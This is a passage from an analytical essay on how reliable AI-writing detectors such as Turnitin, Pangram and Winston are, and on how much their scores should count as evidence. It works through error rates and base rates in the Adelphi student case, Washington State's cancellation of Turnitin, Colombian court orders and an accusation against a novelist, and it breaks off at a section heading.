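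The overlapping windows also make a 100% score less remarkable than it sounds. Neighboring sentences share most of their windows, so 30 flagged sentences are not 30 separate pieces of evidence. An essay in an even style may fall entirely above or entirely below the threshold. Newby's mother told Newsday that he and his tutors went over his essays repeatedly, "sentence by sentence", which might have made the style more even, though nobody has tested this.

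Steptoe's lawyers warn universities against relying too much on detectors, but they describe the typical output as a likelihood, "i.e., an 85% likelihood". That reading is wrong for Turnitin, whose 100% score they discuss in the same guidance. Read as a likelihood, Newby's score would be a claim of certainty that Turnitin never made. Turnitin tells teachers to treat the figure as a single data point, not a definitive answer.

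### The stated error rates

The relevant figure for an accused student is the false positive rate for whole documents, which Turnitin puts below 1%. The company ran its detector on 719,877 student papers written before 2019, before students had chatbots that could write an essay. It wrongly flagged 0.51% of them, or roughly 3,700 papers. On a separate set of about 9,000 essays, the rate was 0.87% for native English speakers and 0.86% for English learners.

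These rates apply only to documents with at least 300 words of prose, and a document counts as flagged only if the software attributes at least 20% of it to AI. Turnitin found more errors below 20% and no longer displays those scores. In the company's tests, the detector identified 91% of the documents containing AI writing in a mixed set of 2,970, and 77% of texts by GPT-4, a leading model in 2023.

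With those figures, an AI-written essay is about 179 times as likely to be flagged as a human-written one (91.18% divided by 0.51%). If AI wrote 10% of the essays in a course, a flagged essay would have a 95% chance of being AI-written. With the higher false positive rate of 0.87%, the chance would be 92%. If Turnitin's test results are taken at face value, the 100% score is strong evidence against Newby, but well short of certainty.

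The share of flags that are wrong can be roughly checked without guessing how many students cheat. Turnitin (2023) reported that by May 2023, 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions had scores over 20%. If the detector flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, wrong flags make up less than 1% of all submissions, or at most about a tenth of the flags. This assumes that the false positive rate holds outside the company's tests, and Turnitin acknowledged in the same announcement that real-world results had differed from those in its laboratory.

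Two features of Newby's case make the average rate less informative about him. Summer Chambers, a linguistics doctoral student who has studied the topic, told Newsday that some research suggests detectors might unfairly flag people with conditions such as autism, though more study is needed. Turnitin's white paper has no separate rate for autistic writers. The old papers also can't show how the detector treats students who have read a lot of AI prose and begun to write like it. Oelze raised this possibility in a message to Newby about how hard professors find it to tell AI use from a "generic writing style" that students have absorbed online.

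Turnitin gives a different error rate for sentences, and its explanation of that rate has been confusing. The 2023 announcement gave a "sentence-level false positive rate" of about 4%, meaning that people wrote about 4 of every 100 highlighted sentences. But a false positive rate is the share of human-written sentences that are highlighted. The 2024 white paper uses the term correctly and gives 0.42% for the detector's first version, measured on the pre-2019 papers. A teacher who compared the two figures might think the error had fallen by nine-tenths, but they measure different things on different collections of text.

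Some universities also quote a margin of error. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* warns that Turnitin's appears to be plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a score of 50 could mean anything from 35 to 65. This margin concerns how much of a document AI wrote. Only the false positive rate covers cases where a person wrote the whole document and the software was wrong. If a panel applied the margin to Newby's score, it would conclude that AI wrote between 85% and 100% of his essay, ruling out the possibility he was asking it to consider, that he wrote it all himself.

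### A test with 81 essays

An outside test supports Turnitin's reliability on human writing but casts doubt on the precision of its percentages. *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University and the founder of an AI company, submitted 81 essays to the detector. Some were written entirely by humans, some entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and others were mixtures.

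Turnitin did not flag any of the human-written essays, but it consistently got the proportions wrong in essays that mixed human and AI text. Its scores were often too high when AI had written between 15% and 40% of the words, and consistently too low when AI had written between 70% and 100%. A university that matched its penalties to the percentage would therefore tend to punish light users of AI too severely and heavy users too leniently.

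Turnitin flagged none of the human essays, which is encouraging but doesn't confirm a false positive rate below 1%. Even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would have had a 44% chance of flagging none. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, reasonably replied that scores did rise with the amount of AI text, and that a small set of artificially mixed essays might not represent what students submit.

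If Turnitin's software tends to understate the AI share of heavily AI-written essays, as their low scores suggest, a score of 100% like Newby's should be fairly rare even among them. Human essays can't score 100% more often than they score at least 20%, and they probably do so much less often, but Turnitin has not published how often they do. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much stronger a score of 100% is than a score of 45% as evidence of AI use.

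### One 100% against two zeros

As Marber held, LaCombe should have considered the other two detectors' results. It is harder to say what he should have concluded from them. The three tools split two to one in Newby's favor, but some detectors' results are stronger evidence than others'.

A clean result has a likelihood ratio too. It is the share of AI-written essays that the tool misses, divided by the share of human-written essays that it clears. Take a weak detector that catches half of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Its clean result multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 50/95, or about 0.53. For a strong detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1%, the multiplier is 10/99, or about 0.10. Starting again from a base rate of 10% and Turnitin's published rates, the results are very different:

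| Evidence | Chance that AI wrote the essay |
|---|---|
| Turnitin flag alone | 95% |
| Turnitin flag and two clean results from weak detectors | 85% |
| Turnitin flag and two clean results from strong detectors | 17% |

The last two rows of the table both have two clean results and one flag. Clean results from weak detectors barely help the student, because such tools miss many AI-written essays, but clean results from strong detectors reverse the conclusion. Marber's opinion doesn't give error rates for ZeroGPT or Grammarly's detector, so Newby's essay can't be placed in the table. A panel that took Newby's evidence seriously would have had to look for those rates.

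The table also assumes that the three tools make their mistakes independently. If the two additional detectors work in much the same way, the second clean result may only repeat the first. Counting the two as one result gives 91% with weak detectors and 67% with strong ones. Their errors may also be related to Turnitin's. If detectors tend to misjudge the same human writers, the other two would probably have flagged a human essay that Turnitin wrongly flagged, so their clean results are weaker evidence that a human wrote the essay. But the clean results are stronger evidence if detectors tend to catch the same AI-written essays, because the other two should then have caught one that was easy for Turnitin to detect.

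A gap between 0% and 100% may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose two detectors both report the share of sentences that score above a threshold, and both give every sentence in an essay a raw score of 0.55. The detector with a threshold of 0.50 would display 100%, and the one with a threshold of 0.60 would display 0%. Newby described the two zeros as a "0% chance", but they may not be probabilities.

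The number of detectors someone tried also matters. If AI wrote an essay and each of five weak, independent detectors had a 50% chance of missing it, the student would have an 81% chance of finding at least two that cleared it. There is no indication that the Newbys tried any others. Still, a panel should ask an accused student who presents favorable results which detectors they tried, just as it should ask an accuser.

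More detector results would have been worth little compared with evidence that did not depend on software. Plagiarism Today got the ruling wrong but rightly pointed out that Adelphi could have interviewed the tutors and examined the files behind the essay. Newby's mother remembered several notebooks of handwritten notes. A tutor who had watched the argument develop could have given much stronger evidence than another detector score, but Marber's account of the case doesn't mention anyone at Adelphi asking the tutor what they had seen.

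## Washington State University and the arithmetic of screening every essay

On February 11, 2026, two weeks after the ruling in Newby's case, Washington State University told its instructors that it had cancelled Turnitin's AI detector. It kept the company's plagiarism checker. The university had to decide whether to keep scoring the work of all its students, whereas the judge had dealt with one essay.

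Vice provost Bill Davis gave the reasons for the decision in a memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026). Turnitin had analyzed 148,547 assignments in the fall term of 2024. Davis estimated that, at a false positive rate of 1%, it had probably flagged about 1,485 of them wrongly. Students were increasingly angry about accusations they considered false. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector result was the only evidence. Davis also objected that only instructors see the detector's report, so a student can't raise a problem with it first. Six other research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, had already banned the tool from misconduct cases.

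### The missing number

Davis multiplied correctly, but a false positive rate applies only to human-written work. The figure of 1,485 is therefore the most wrong flags a 1% rate could produce, and it assumes that no student handed in anything written by AI that term. If AI wrote 10% of the assignments, there would be 1,337 wrong flags, and if it wrote 40%, there would be 891.

The 1% is also uncertain. Davis, citing a law library's web guide, wrote that Turnitin claims a rate of 1–2%. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), an explainer on universities and detectors, points out that Turnitin's figure for whole documents is under 1%. The maximum falls to about 760 with the 0.51% that Turnitin measured on old papers, and rises to about 2,970 with 2%.

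Davis did not say how many papers Turnitin flagged, and a hearing board needs that number to estimate how likely a flag is to be wrong. At the 1% rate, at most a tenth of the flags were wrong if Turnitin flagged 15,000 papers, and up to half were wrong if it flagged 3,000.

The hearing-board figure is also easy to misread as meaning that a third of the accused students had written their own essays. The boards found the evidence insufficient, which left authorship open, as Marber's ruling did at Adelphi. The figure is more informative about the accusers. Washington State does not allow a detector result as the sole support for a misconduct case. If that rule already applied in those years, instructors ignored it in at least a third of the cases that reached a board.

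### How often a flag would be right

The table below shows the expected results for Davis's 148,547 assignments at three possible base rates. As in the earlier example, it assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers. It compares a false positive rate of 1% with one of 0.01%, or one error in 10,000 human-written papers. The lower rate is close to those advertised for some newer detectors. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives 0.004% for academic essays.

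| Share of papers AI wrote | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 1% | Share of flags that are right | Wrong flags at 0.01% | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,674 | 1,456 | 65% | 15 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 13,369 | 1,337 | 91% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 40% | 53,477 | 891 | 98% | 9 | 99.98% |

At the 1% rate, the number of wrong flags is almost the same in the first two rows, but the share of flags that are wrong drops from 35% in the first to 9% in the second. Davis's estimate would have been about the same at either kind of university.

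Nobody knows exactly which row fits Washington State. Turnitin reported that its detector scored 14.8% of English-language submissions between October 2025 and February 2026 as at least 80% AI-written, up from 3.3% in mid-2023. That figure includes some wrong flags and misses some AI-written work, but the second row is probably the closest for an average institution. If fewer than 1% of human-written papers score 80% or higher, at most about one in 15 of the flags at that level is wrong.

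Other estimates measure the share of students who use AI, not the share of papers written with it. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a British survey in which 12% of undergraduates had put AI-generated text straight into their assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Rates can be much higher where nobody checks. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that 56% of applicants to one American master's program in 2025 submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labeled as AI-written.

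In the 10% row, a 1% rate gives ten correct flags for every wrong one. If the cases that reach a hearing board are typical of all flags, a board that dismisses every case resting only on a detector clears ten students who used AI for every one who didn't. The English jurist William Blackstone thought that ratio acceptable for crimes, and a university could reasonably agree. But it has to know the ratio first, and it can't get that from the figure of 1,485.

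The detector may catch fewer than the assumed 90% of AI-written papers, because students can use a "humanizer", software that rewrites AI text to make it harder to detect. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), more than 96% of AI-labeled rewrites escaped both Pangram and GPTZero after humanizing. If AI wrote 10% of Washington State's papers and every student involved had used a humanizer, the detector would have caught about 600 of them and still flagged 1,337 human-written papers. Fewer than a third of its flags would have been right, so students who evade the detector make a flag weaker evidence against everyone else.

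### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation when it switched off the same detector in August 2023. Its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) notes that the university submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If the detector had existed then, a 1% false positive rate could have led it to label around 750 of them as partly AI-written.

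For those papers, the estimate is about right. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so people had written nearly all of them, and nearly every flag would have been wrong whatever the false positive rate. But the university was deciding about later papers, written when students had chatbots. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that by July 2023 Turnitin had flagged 10.3% of 65 million papers as at least 20% AI-written. At that rate, Turnitin would have flagged about 7,700 of Vanderbilt's 75,000 papers, and at most 750 of those flags, or roughly a tenth, would have been wrong.

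The percentages in the table also apply to Vanderbilt, but the counts are smaller. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier would wrongly flag 735 papers and correctly flag 1,350 if AI wrote 2% of them. Those counts would be 675 and 6,750 if AI wrote 10%, and 450 and 27,000 if it wrote 40%. At a 0.01% false positive rate, the classifier would wrongly flag fewer than ten papers in every case.

The figure has changed in retelling. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* refers to "hundreds" of papers that the detector would have wrongly flagged. GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools*, on a commercial site, restates the estimate as 750 students falsely accused each year. Vanderbilt wrote about papers the software could have mislabeled. One student may write several of those papers, and an instructor who sees a flag may not accuse the student.

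Northern Illinois University's teaching center applied the same method to the whole country. If 2.235 million new students write ten essays each, a 1% false positive rate could produce 223,500 false flags, "assuming all were written by humans", an assumption that Davis left out. An honest student who wrote ten essays a year for four years would have about a 33% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate and a 0.4% chance at the 0.01% rate, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a style that triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. Most students would then face a smaller risk, and a few would face a much larger one.

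### Groups inside the average

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of the human-written essays from one group of students and 0.56% of everyone else's, and the first group writes a tenth of all human-written essays. The overall rate is still 1%, but half of the wrong flags fall on the first group. If AI wrote 10% of the essays in each group, a flag would be right 95% of the time for most students and only 67% of the time for the first group.

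The best-known example of such a gap is in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays written by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors.

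Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word. Writers with a smaller English vocabulary are more predictable, so their essays have lower perplexity, as AI text often does. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. That experiment supports the explanation better than the original comparison, in which the two groups of writers also differed in age, country and topic. The researchers acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

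Tests of current commercial detectors have not found the same gap. The admissions study tested GPTZero and Pangram at their strictest settings on essays from before ChatGPT. They wrongly flagged 0.8% and 0.3% of applicants, each of whom had submitted several essays. The rate was no higher for international applicants or for people who had taken English tests. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech with one commercial detector and two they built themselves, and found no systematic bias. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native speakers', apparently because their grammar mistakes affected predictability more than their smaller vocabulary did.

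*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a person made some detectors more likely to flag the same manuscript and others less likely. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, though that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

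In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (2025), Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues ran 16 public detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most of the detectors flagged English learners more often than other students, and they flagged non-white English learners more often than white ones. The most accurate detector showed almost no gap for English learners. Only 12 of the 64 effects the researchers examined, across gender, race, English-learner status and family income, were both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

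The evidence on autistic writers, which could bear on Newby's case, is thinner. Summer Chambers, the linguist who told Newsday that more study was needed, has since co-written a paper on the subject, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. With posts cut to 300 words each, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is real but small, and because the detector is so old, the result is only weak evidence about Turnitin's.

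For students writing in a second language, the bigger risk may now come from permitted uses of AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* describes tests on published abstracts in which Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly AI-edited texts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. These aren't false positives in the usual sense, because AI did change the text. But if a course lets students use AI to translate or polish their own writing, an accusation of cheating based on such a flag would still be false. A false positive rate measured on purely human writing doesn't cover these students.

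### The case for keeping a detector

The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records some instructors' objections to the cancellation. They pointed out that the university had already prohibited cases based only on a detector score, so Davis was cancelling the tool largely because of a use that was already forbidden. Some treated a flag as a reason to look further, for example by comparing the paper with the student's earlier writing. They also asked to see the data behind the reports of student distress, and asked what would replace the detector in online courses with a lot of writing. The Senate replied that the cancellation came mid-semester because of the subscription's renewal date, and agreed that instructors should have had more warning.

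Using the score as a reason to look further makes statistical sense. At a 10% base rate, an instructor who follows up only on flagged papers would examine about one paper in ten, and most of those would be worth examining. The alternative is human suspicion, which is much less reliable. In one experiment, five admissions officers judged essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. About 68% of the essays the officers considered likely to be AI were ones GPTZero had classified that way. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 90 for the detector in the table. If AI wrote only a tenth of the essays, the officers' suspicions would be right about 19% of the time. Cancelling a detector doesn't stop instructors from suspecting students, and it may make their suspicions less accurate.

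The weak point is that instructors may not look further. The Senate replied that faculty generally don't rely on the software alone. The hearing-board figure shows that many instructors who brought cases did rely on it alone, but it leaves out those who followed up and dropped their suspicions.

Deterrence is harder to assess, because neither Davis nor the instructors offered any measurement of it. The master's program in the admissions study made applicants sign a statement that they had not used AI but ran no detector on their essays, and more than half of the 2025 applicants submitted AI-written work. The unenforced rule evidently deterred few of them. It is unclear whether a detector would have deterred them, especially if they knew about humanizers.

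Undetected cheating also harms people who follow the rules. AI improved the applicants' essays, particularly their grammar and style, so those who obeyed the rule were competing against more polished work. Honest students face the same problem in a course when instructors grade them against their classmates. Davis counted the false flags that cancellation would prevent, but not the correct flags it would give up. At a 10% base rate, the detector would have made about 13,400 correct flags in one term.

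In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) offers a narrower defense, arguing that detection is more manageable in standardized tests, where the questions are fixed and testers have plenty of genuine answers for measuring error rates. Testers can also record keystrokes and pauses, which helps them tell composing from copying. Ordinary coursework has few of these advantages.

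### What universities decided in 2026

Universities have dropped Turnitin for different reasons, not all of them related to false flags. Arcadia University, in Pennsylvania, suspended the AI detector in June. The university's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) explains that the university let the contract lapse on legal advice because the terms had changed.

Some universities in Britain have gone further and given up Turnitin altogether. The University of Southampton declined to renew its contract over concerns that students' work was being used to train AI, which Turnitin denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). In October, Luckhurst (2026) reported in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* that Newcastle and Westminster had followed. By late November, University College London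 was also reviewing its use of Turnitin amid worries about AI training, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). It would be a misreading to count these four as universities that found the detector inaccurate.

Doubts about accuracy play a larger part in the United States. Yale's teaching center does not endorse AI detectors, and Cornell advises that they are unlikely to be a workable solution. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes universities turning away from the tools even as chatbots make large-scale cheating easier.

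Universities that keep a detector have less reason to announce it than those that cancel, so news reports probably exaggerate the trend toward cancelling. In 2023, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had enabled its AI detector. California State University's campuses together paid an extra $163,000 for it in 2025, according to Local News Matters. *Accessing and Interpreting AI Writing Detection in Canvas (Turnitin)*, published by mdiack for faculty at Southern University, explains how to access the detector and sets limits on how to use its results. Washington State also limited how results could be used, but it still cancelled its detector.

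## Colombia's Supreme Court and the brief scored 7 per cent human

In early 2026, the criminal chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court cited an AI detector score in one of its rulings, order AP760-2026. The judges suspected that AI had written a lawyer's appeal, so they ran the brief through Winston AI, a commercial detector, and got a result of "7% human content". They also checked it with other tools and ruled the appeal inadmissible.

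Critics then ran the court's own order through a detector, which scored it 93% AI. If 7% human means 93% AI, the order and the lawyer's brief got the same score.

### From a score to a legal conclusion

The appeal was a request for cassation, which is a final, narrow review of a criminal judgment, not a third trial. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AP1902-2026* (2026), a later order from the same chamber, explains the test for admitting such a request. The brief must identify a type of error listed in the law, explain it, and show that it changed the outcome, regardless of who or what drafted the brief.

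A detector score can't settle whether a cassation appeal is admissible. A score of 7% human doesn't change whether the brief identified a proper error, and without one the judges could have rejected it whoever wrote it.

A score might still matter for disciplining the lawyer, but the judges would have to know that human-written legal prose in Spanish rarely scores so low, and show that the lawyer used AI and broke a duty by using it. Showing a breach is difficult because AP1902-2026 leaves room for lawyers to use electronic aids, as long as they check whatever they file. Guidelines that the body administering Colombia's courts adopted in December 2024 restrict judges' and court staff's use of AI for tasks such as weighing evidence. In July, Ceballos (2026) reported in *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la IA en la justicia* that the Constitutional Court and the national judicial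 disciplinary commission had also set limits on AI in the justice system.

The phrase "7% human content" is also ambiguous. It sounds like a share score, meaning that a person wrote about one word in 14, as might happen if a lawyer drafted an argument and had a chatbot rewrite most of it. But it could be a class probability, meaning a 7% chance that a person wrote the brief, which would not measure how much of the text came from AI.

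### Rejecting a brief for what it contains

On March 20, 2026, the chamber dealt with another AI-assisted brief, this time without needing a detector. A defense lawyer appealing a 16-year sentence for child sexual abuse stated in the brief that AI had helped to write it. Its five complaints all followed the same template and did not name the defendant, the victim or any witness.

The judges rejected the complaints one by one, for reasons that would apply equally to a brief written by a careless human. The first complaint alleged a "false judgment of certainty", which is not among the factual errors that cassation recognizes. The fifth objected that the lower court had given only generic answers to the defense's arguments, so the judges quoted the passages in which that court had answered them.

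The order also listed what the chamber regards as signs of AI: irrelevant citations, rulings that don't exist, traces of a user's instructions, and flat, generic wording. Nonexistent rulings and traces of instructions are much stronger evidence than generic wording. The order complained of lawyers who file briefs made largely from documents in other cases or copy out their earlier appeals, so generic briefs are not new.

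AP1902-2026 cites AP760-2026 as a similar case, in which technological checks had revealed the use of AI. It leaves open how reliable those checks are and acknowledges that they could be criticized as still "intuitive", because they look for word-for-word copying of earlier rulings, certain words and even excellent writing. A footnote adds that judges' decisions, especially standardized ones, have long had these features. That is a good reason to doubt a detector's score for a legal document, because a tool that reacts to these features would also flag decisions by judges who had never used a chatbot.

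The Corte Suprema de Justicia (2026) later summarized the order in a digest of its case law, under a heading about the improper use of AI in cassation briefs. The digest reproduces the passage on reliability but omits the footnote.

### The lawyer who cited ten rulings that don't exist

AP760-2026 is easy to confuse with another Colombian order about AI, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026). In that order, dated February 13, the civil chamber penalized a lawyer for citing invented case law. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica* puts the fine at 15 times the monthly minimum wage and describes it as the court's first sanction of this kind.

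The civil chamber could also identify the problems in the lawyer's filing without a detector. The filing cited six Supreme Court rulings that the judges couldn't find, and relied on numbered items in an article of the procedural code that has none and concerns documentary evidence. In November 2025 the judges told the lawyer about the problems, warned of a possible sanction and allowed three days for an explanation. They also sent the notice to the lawyer's registered email address.

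The lawyer blamed a transcription error and filed a correction with four new rulings, saying they could be verified with the office that indexes the court's decisions. The judges asked that office, which found no record of any of the ten rulings. The lawyer admitted only then that the mistakes might have come from an AI program.

A typing error might explain one missing ruling, but it can't plausibly explain ten, several of them with quotations. The offense was citing false sources, so the fine would have been justified even if the lawyer had made up the rulings without any help. A score of "7% human" can't be checked against an index the way a cited ruling can. Someone who cites the fine as evidence that Colombian courts rely on AI detectors has confused the two orders.

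### What the judges would have needed

To interpret Winston's score, the judges needed to know how often Spanish legal briefs written by people score as low as 7% human. Turnitin's false positive rate of under 1% would not help, because it applies to a different detector and was measured mostly on student papers. A general figure for Winston would be little better, because legal writing repeats set phrases and quotes statutes at length.

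The Supreme Court could measure how often the detector scores human-written briefs at 7% human or lower by testing briefs from its own archive that lawyers filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After removing confidential details, it could run 300 of them through the detector. If none scored that low, the court could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%.

The table gives the probability that AI wrote a brief scored 7% human or lower, depending on how likely AI authorship seemed before the check. It assumes that 90% of AI-written briefs score that low.

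| Human-written briefs that score this low | If AI writes one brief in five | If the judges thought AI use as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 31% | 64% |

The score would be strong evidence at an error rate of 1%, and the lawyer would need a good answer to it, but at 50% it would add little to the judges' suspicion. The figures in the last column are too high if the judges and the detector reacted to the same stock legal phrases. The other tools may have reacted to those phrases too.

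Even with a known error rate, a court should tell the lawyer about the score and wait for a reply. The civil chamber's procedure is a good model. The judges asked for an explanation, had the citations checked and notified the lawyer of the result. The admission that followed was better evidence than any detector could have provided. A lawyer who wrote the brief could send drafts, notes or the document's editing history, and one who used AI only to correct grammar could say so. The lawyer also needs to know which tool the judges used, which pages they submitted and what the other tools reported. AP1902-2026 notes that a lawyer can challenge a finding of inadmissibility through a procedure called insistence, but only after the judges have decided.

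### Old documents as counter-tests

In a counter-test, someone tries to discredit a detector by running a text of known origin, or the accuser's own text, through it. After AP760-2026, critics reported that the order scored 93% AI, a 2019 legal filing scored 95%, and a 2020 thesis scored 100%.

The two older documents are the better evidence. No chatbot of the time could plausibly have written a legal filing or a thesis in Spanish, so both results are proven false positives, as long as the critics used the original text. Both scores were also extreme. If the critics used Winston, the tool had given human authors scores at least as high as the lawyer's 93%, so its mistakes are not limited to borderline cases.

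But two errors don't give an error rate unless we know how many documents people tested. If a critic picked two old documents in advance, tested only those and saw both flagged, a false positive rate of 1% would be very hard to believe, because the chance of that happening would be 1 in 10,000. If 200 lawyers each tested one old filing, the same rate would produce two false flags on average, and the lawyers with clean results would have little reason to post them. Someone who wants to use a counter-test as evidence should choose the documents before testing them and publish every result.

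### The order's own score

The score of 93% for the order attracted attention because it seemed to catch the judges doing what they had criticized. As a test of the detector it is weaker than the other two, because outsiders don't know how the judges wrote the order. There are at least three explanations:

- The detector wrongly flagged human-written legal prose. This would count against the score for the brief.
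- The judges or their staff used AI. The detector would then have been right, and its score for the brief would be more believable.
- The order quoted a lot of the brief. AP1902-2026 quotes only short fragments of the lawyer's text, but if AP760-2026 reproduced long passages, an accurate detector could have flagged them.

Some Colombian judges have used AI. AC739-2026 describes a 2024 case in which the Constitutional Court found AI-generated content in a judge's ruling, and another in which a trial judge used AI to draft a conviction before hearing the closing arguments. In the latter case, the criminal chamber intervened to protect the defendant's right to an impartial trial. The second explanation is therefore possible, but a detector score doesn't establish it, just as the 7% score didn't establish how the lawyer wrote the brief.

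The judges' own use of AI isn't evidence that the lawyer wrote the brief, though readers may reasonably think it was inconsistent of them to complain about a lawyer using it.

### GPTZero on a short and a long extract

In another counter-test, GPTZero scored a text as 100% AI when given only its opening words and 100% human when given a longer extract.

If the longer extract included the opening, at least one result was wrong, despite showing complete certainty. GPTZero scores the submitted text as a whole and has a separate class for mixtures. If AI wrote the opening, the longer extract could be mixed or entirely AI-written, but not entirely human. This counter-test doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the text, so it avoids the main problem with the order's score.

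The result for the opening words is probably the less reliable one. Very short passages can sharply raise a detector's false positive rate, as *How Short Is Too Short?* found with Binoculars. Legal documents make the problem worse because their first lines are often the least original. AP1902-2026 opens with a judge's name, a case number, a date and a stock sentence announcing a decision on admissibility, and any lawyer in Colombia might begin a summary of the case in nearly the same words.

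The reversal is a good reason to ignore scores for a few lines of text, but it does little to discredit a score for a complete brief. It also shows how either side could cheat. A 20-page document contains thousands of possible extracts, and a person can try different lengths until the detector gives the result they want. Courts and critics should submit the whole document or state exactly which part they used.

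### Texts that language models know by heart

In the best-known counter-test, some early detectors labeled the US Constitution as AI-written. Much of this error may come from the document's fame. Early detectors often treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and the Constitution appears so often in training data that language models can recite long passages of it. An unpublished brief doesn't have this problem, so errors on famous texts will exaggerate a detector's errors on ordinary ones.

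A correct result for the Constitution isn't very informative either, because a company can add a few famous documents, labeled as human, to its detector's training examples without making the detector better at judging a student's essay.

The same objection might apply to the Colombian thesis if it was available online, though a model is much less likely to have memorized a thesis than a constitution. The objection is weakest for the 2019 filing, especially if it was never published. Memorization can still affect new briefs, because lawyers quote the constitution, the penal code and well-known rulings. A brief with several pages of quotations may look predictable even if the lawyer wrote the whole argument. A court could reduce the problem by removing the quotations before running the detector.

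### Rignol v. Yale

Thierry Rignol, who was enrolled in Yale's executive MBA program, sued the university after it suspended him in a dispute over AI use on a final exam. To discredit GPTZero in court, he ran writing by Yale's president through the detector.

Choosing the president was clever, because Yale would have to either doubt the detector or suggest that its president had used AI. As statistical evidence, though, a president's writing is no better than anyone else's. A flag on a recent speech might be correct, unlike a flag on something written before chatbots, which is certainly a false positive. Articles by a prominent academic are also more likely than exam answers to be in a language model's training data. A better comparison would have been answers to similar exams from before 2022, written under the same conditions. Yale was in a better position than Rignol to provide them.

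In May 2025 a federal judge refused Rignol's request for a preliminary injunction, which protects someone while a lawsuit continues. A person who asks for one normally has to show, among other things, that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair. The refusal therefore did not establish that GPTZero was reliable or that Rignol had used AI, just as the ruling in Newby's favor at Adelphi did not establish that he had written his essay.

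## Detector scores as evidence against authors: Shy Girl and the Caine Prize

Students and lawyers accused of using AI can usually appeal, but authors accused in the press have no such procedure, and a publisher or prize committee may have only days to decide what to do. Two such accusations in 2026 relied partly on Pangram, a detector from a company that Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded in 2023. Pangram has become popular among writers, journalists and academics, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*.

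### Shy Girl

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and Hachette brought out a British edition that November. In March 2026, with an American edition on the way, the New York Times raised questions about the book. Spero's test had suggested that AI generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The Times also analysed the book with several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and other patterns common in AI prose. Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one.

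Ballard denied using AI and said an editor was responsible for the passages in question. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the Times.

Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, writes that readers found the first evidence by analyzing the book, so the score did not start the dispute. She says the Times worked from material that the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy had presented. She presumes that Hachette found the evidence overwhelming, but she can't explain why it waited for the newspaper.

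Friedman also writes that Ballard "confessed to the role of AI herself". Readers could easily mistake this for an admission that Ballard used AI, which she denies. Her account and the 78% could both be correct, because the score depends only on the text, not on who put the words there. Hachette might reasonably refuse to sell AI prose no matter who added it. To find out whether Ballard deceived anyone, it would need the manuscript she gave the editor, the files that came back and the messages between them.

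### What the 78% measured

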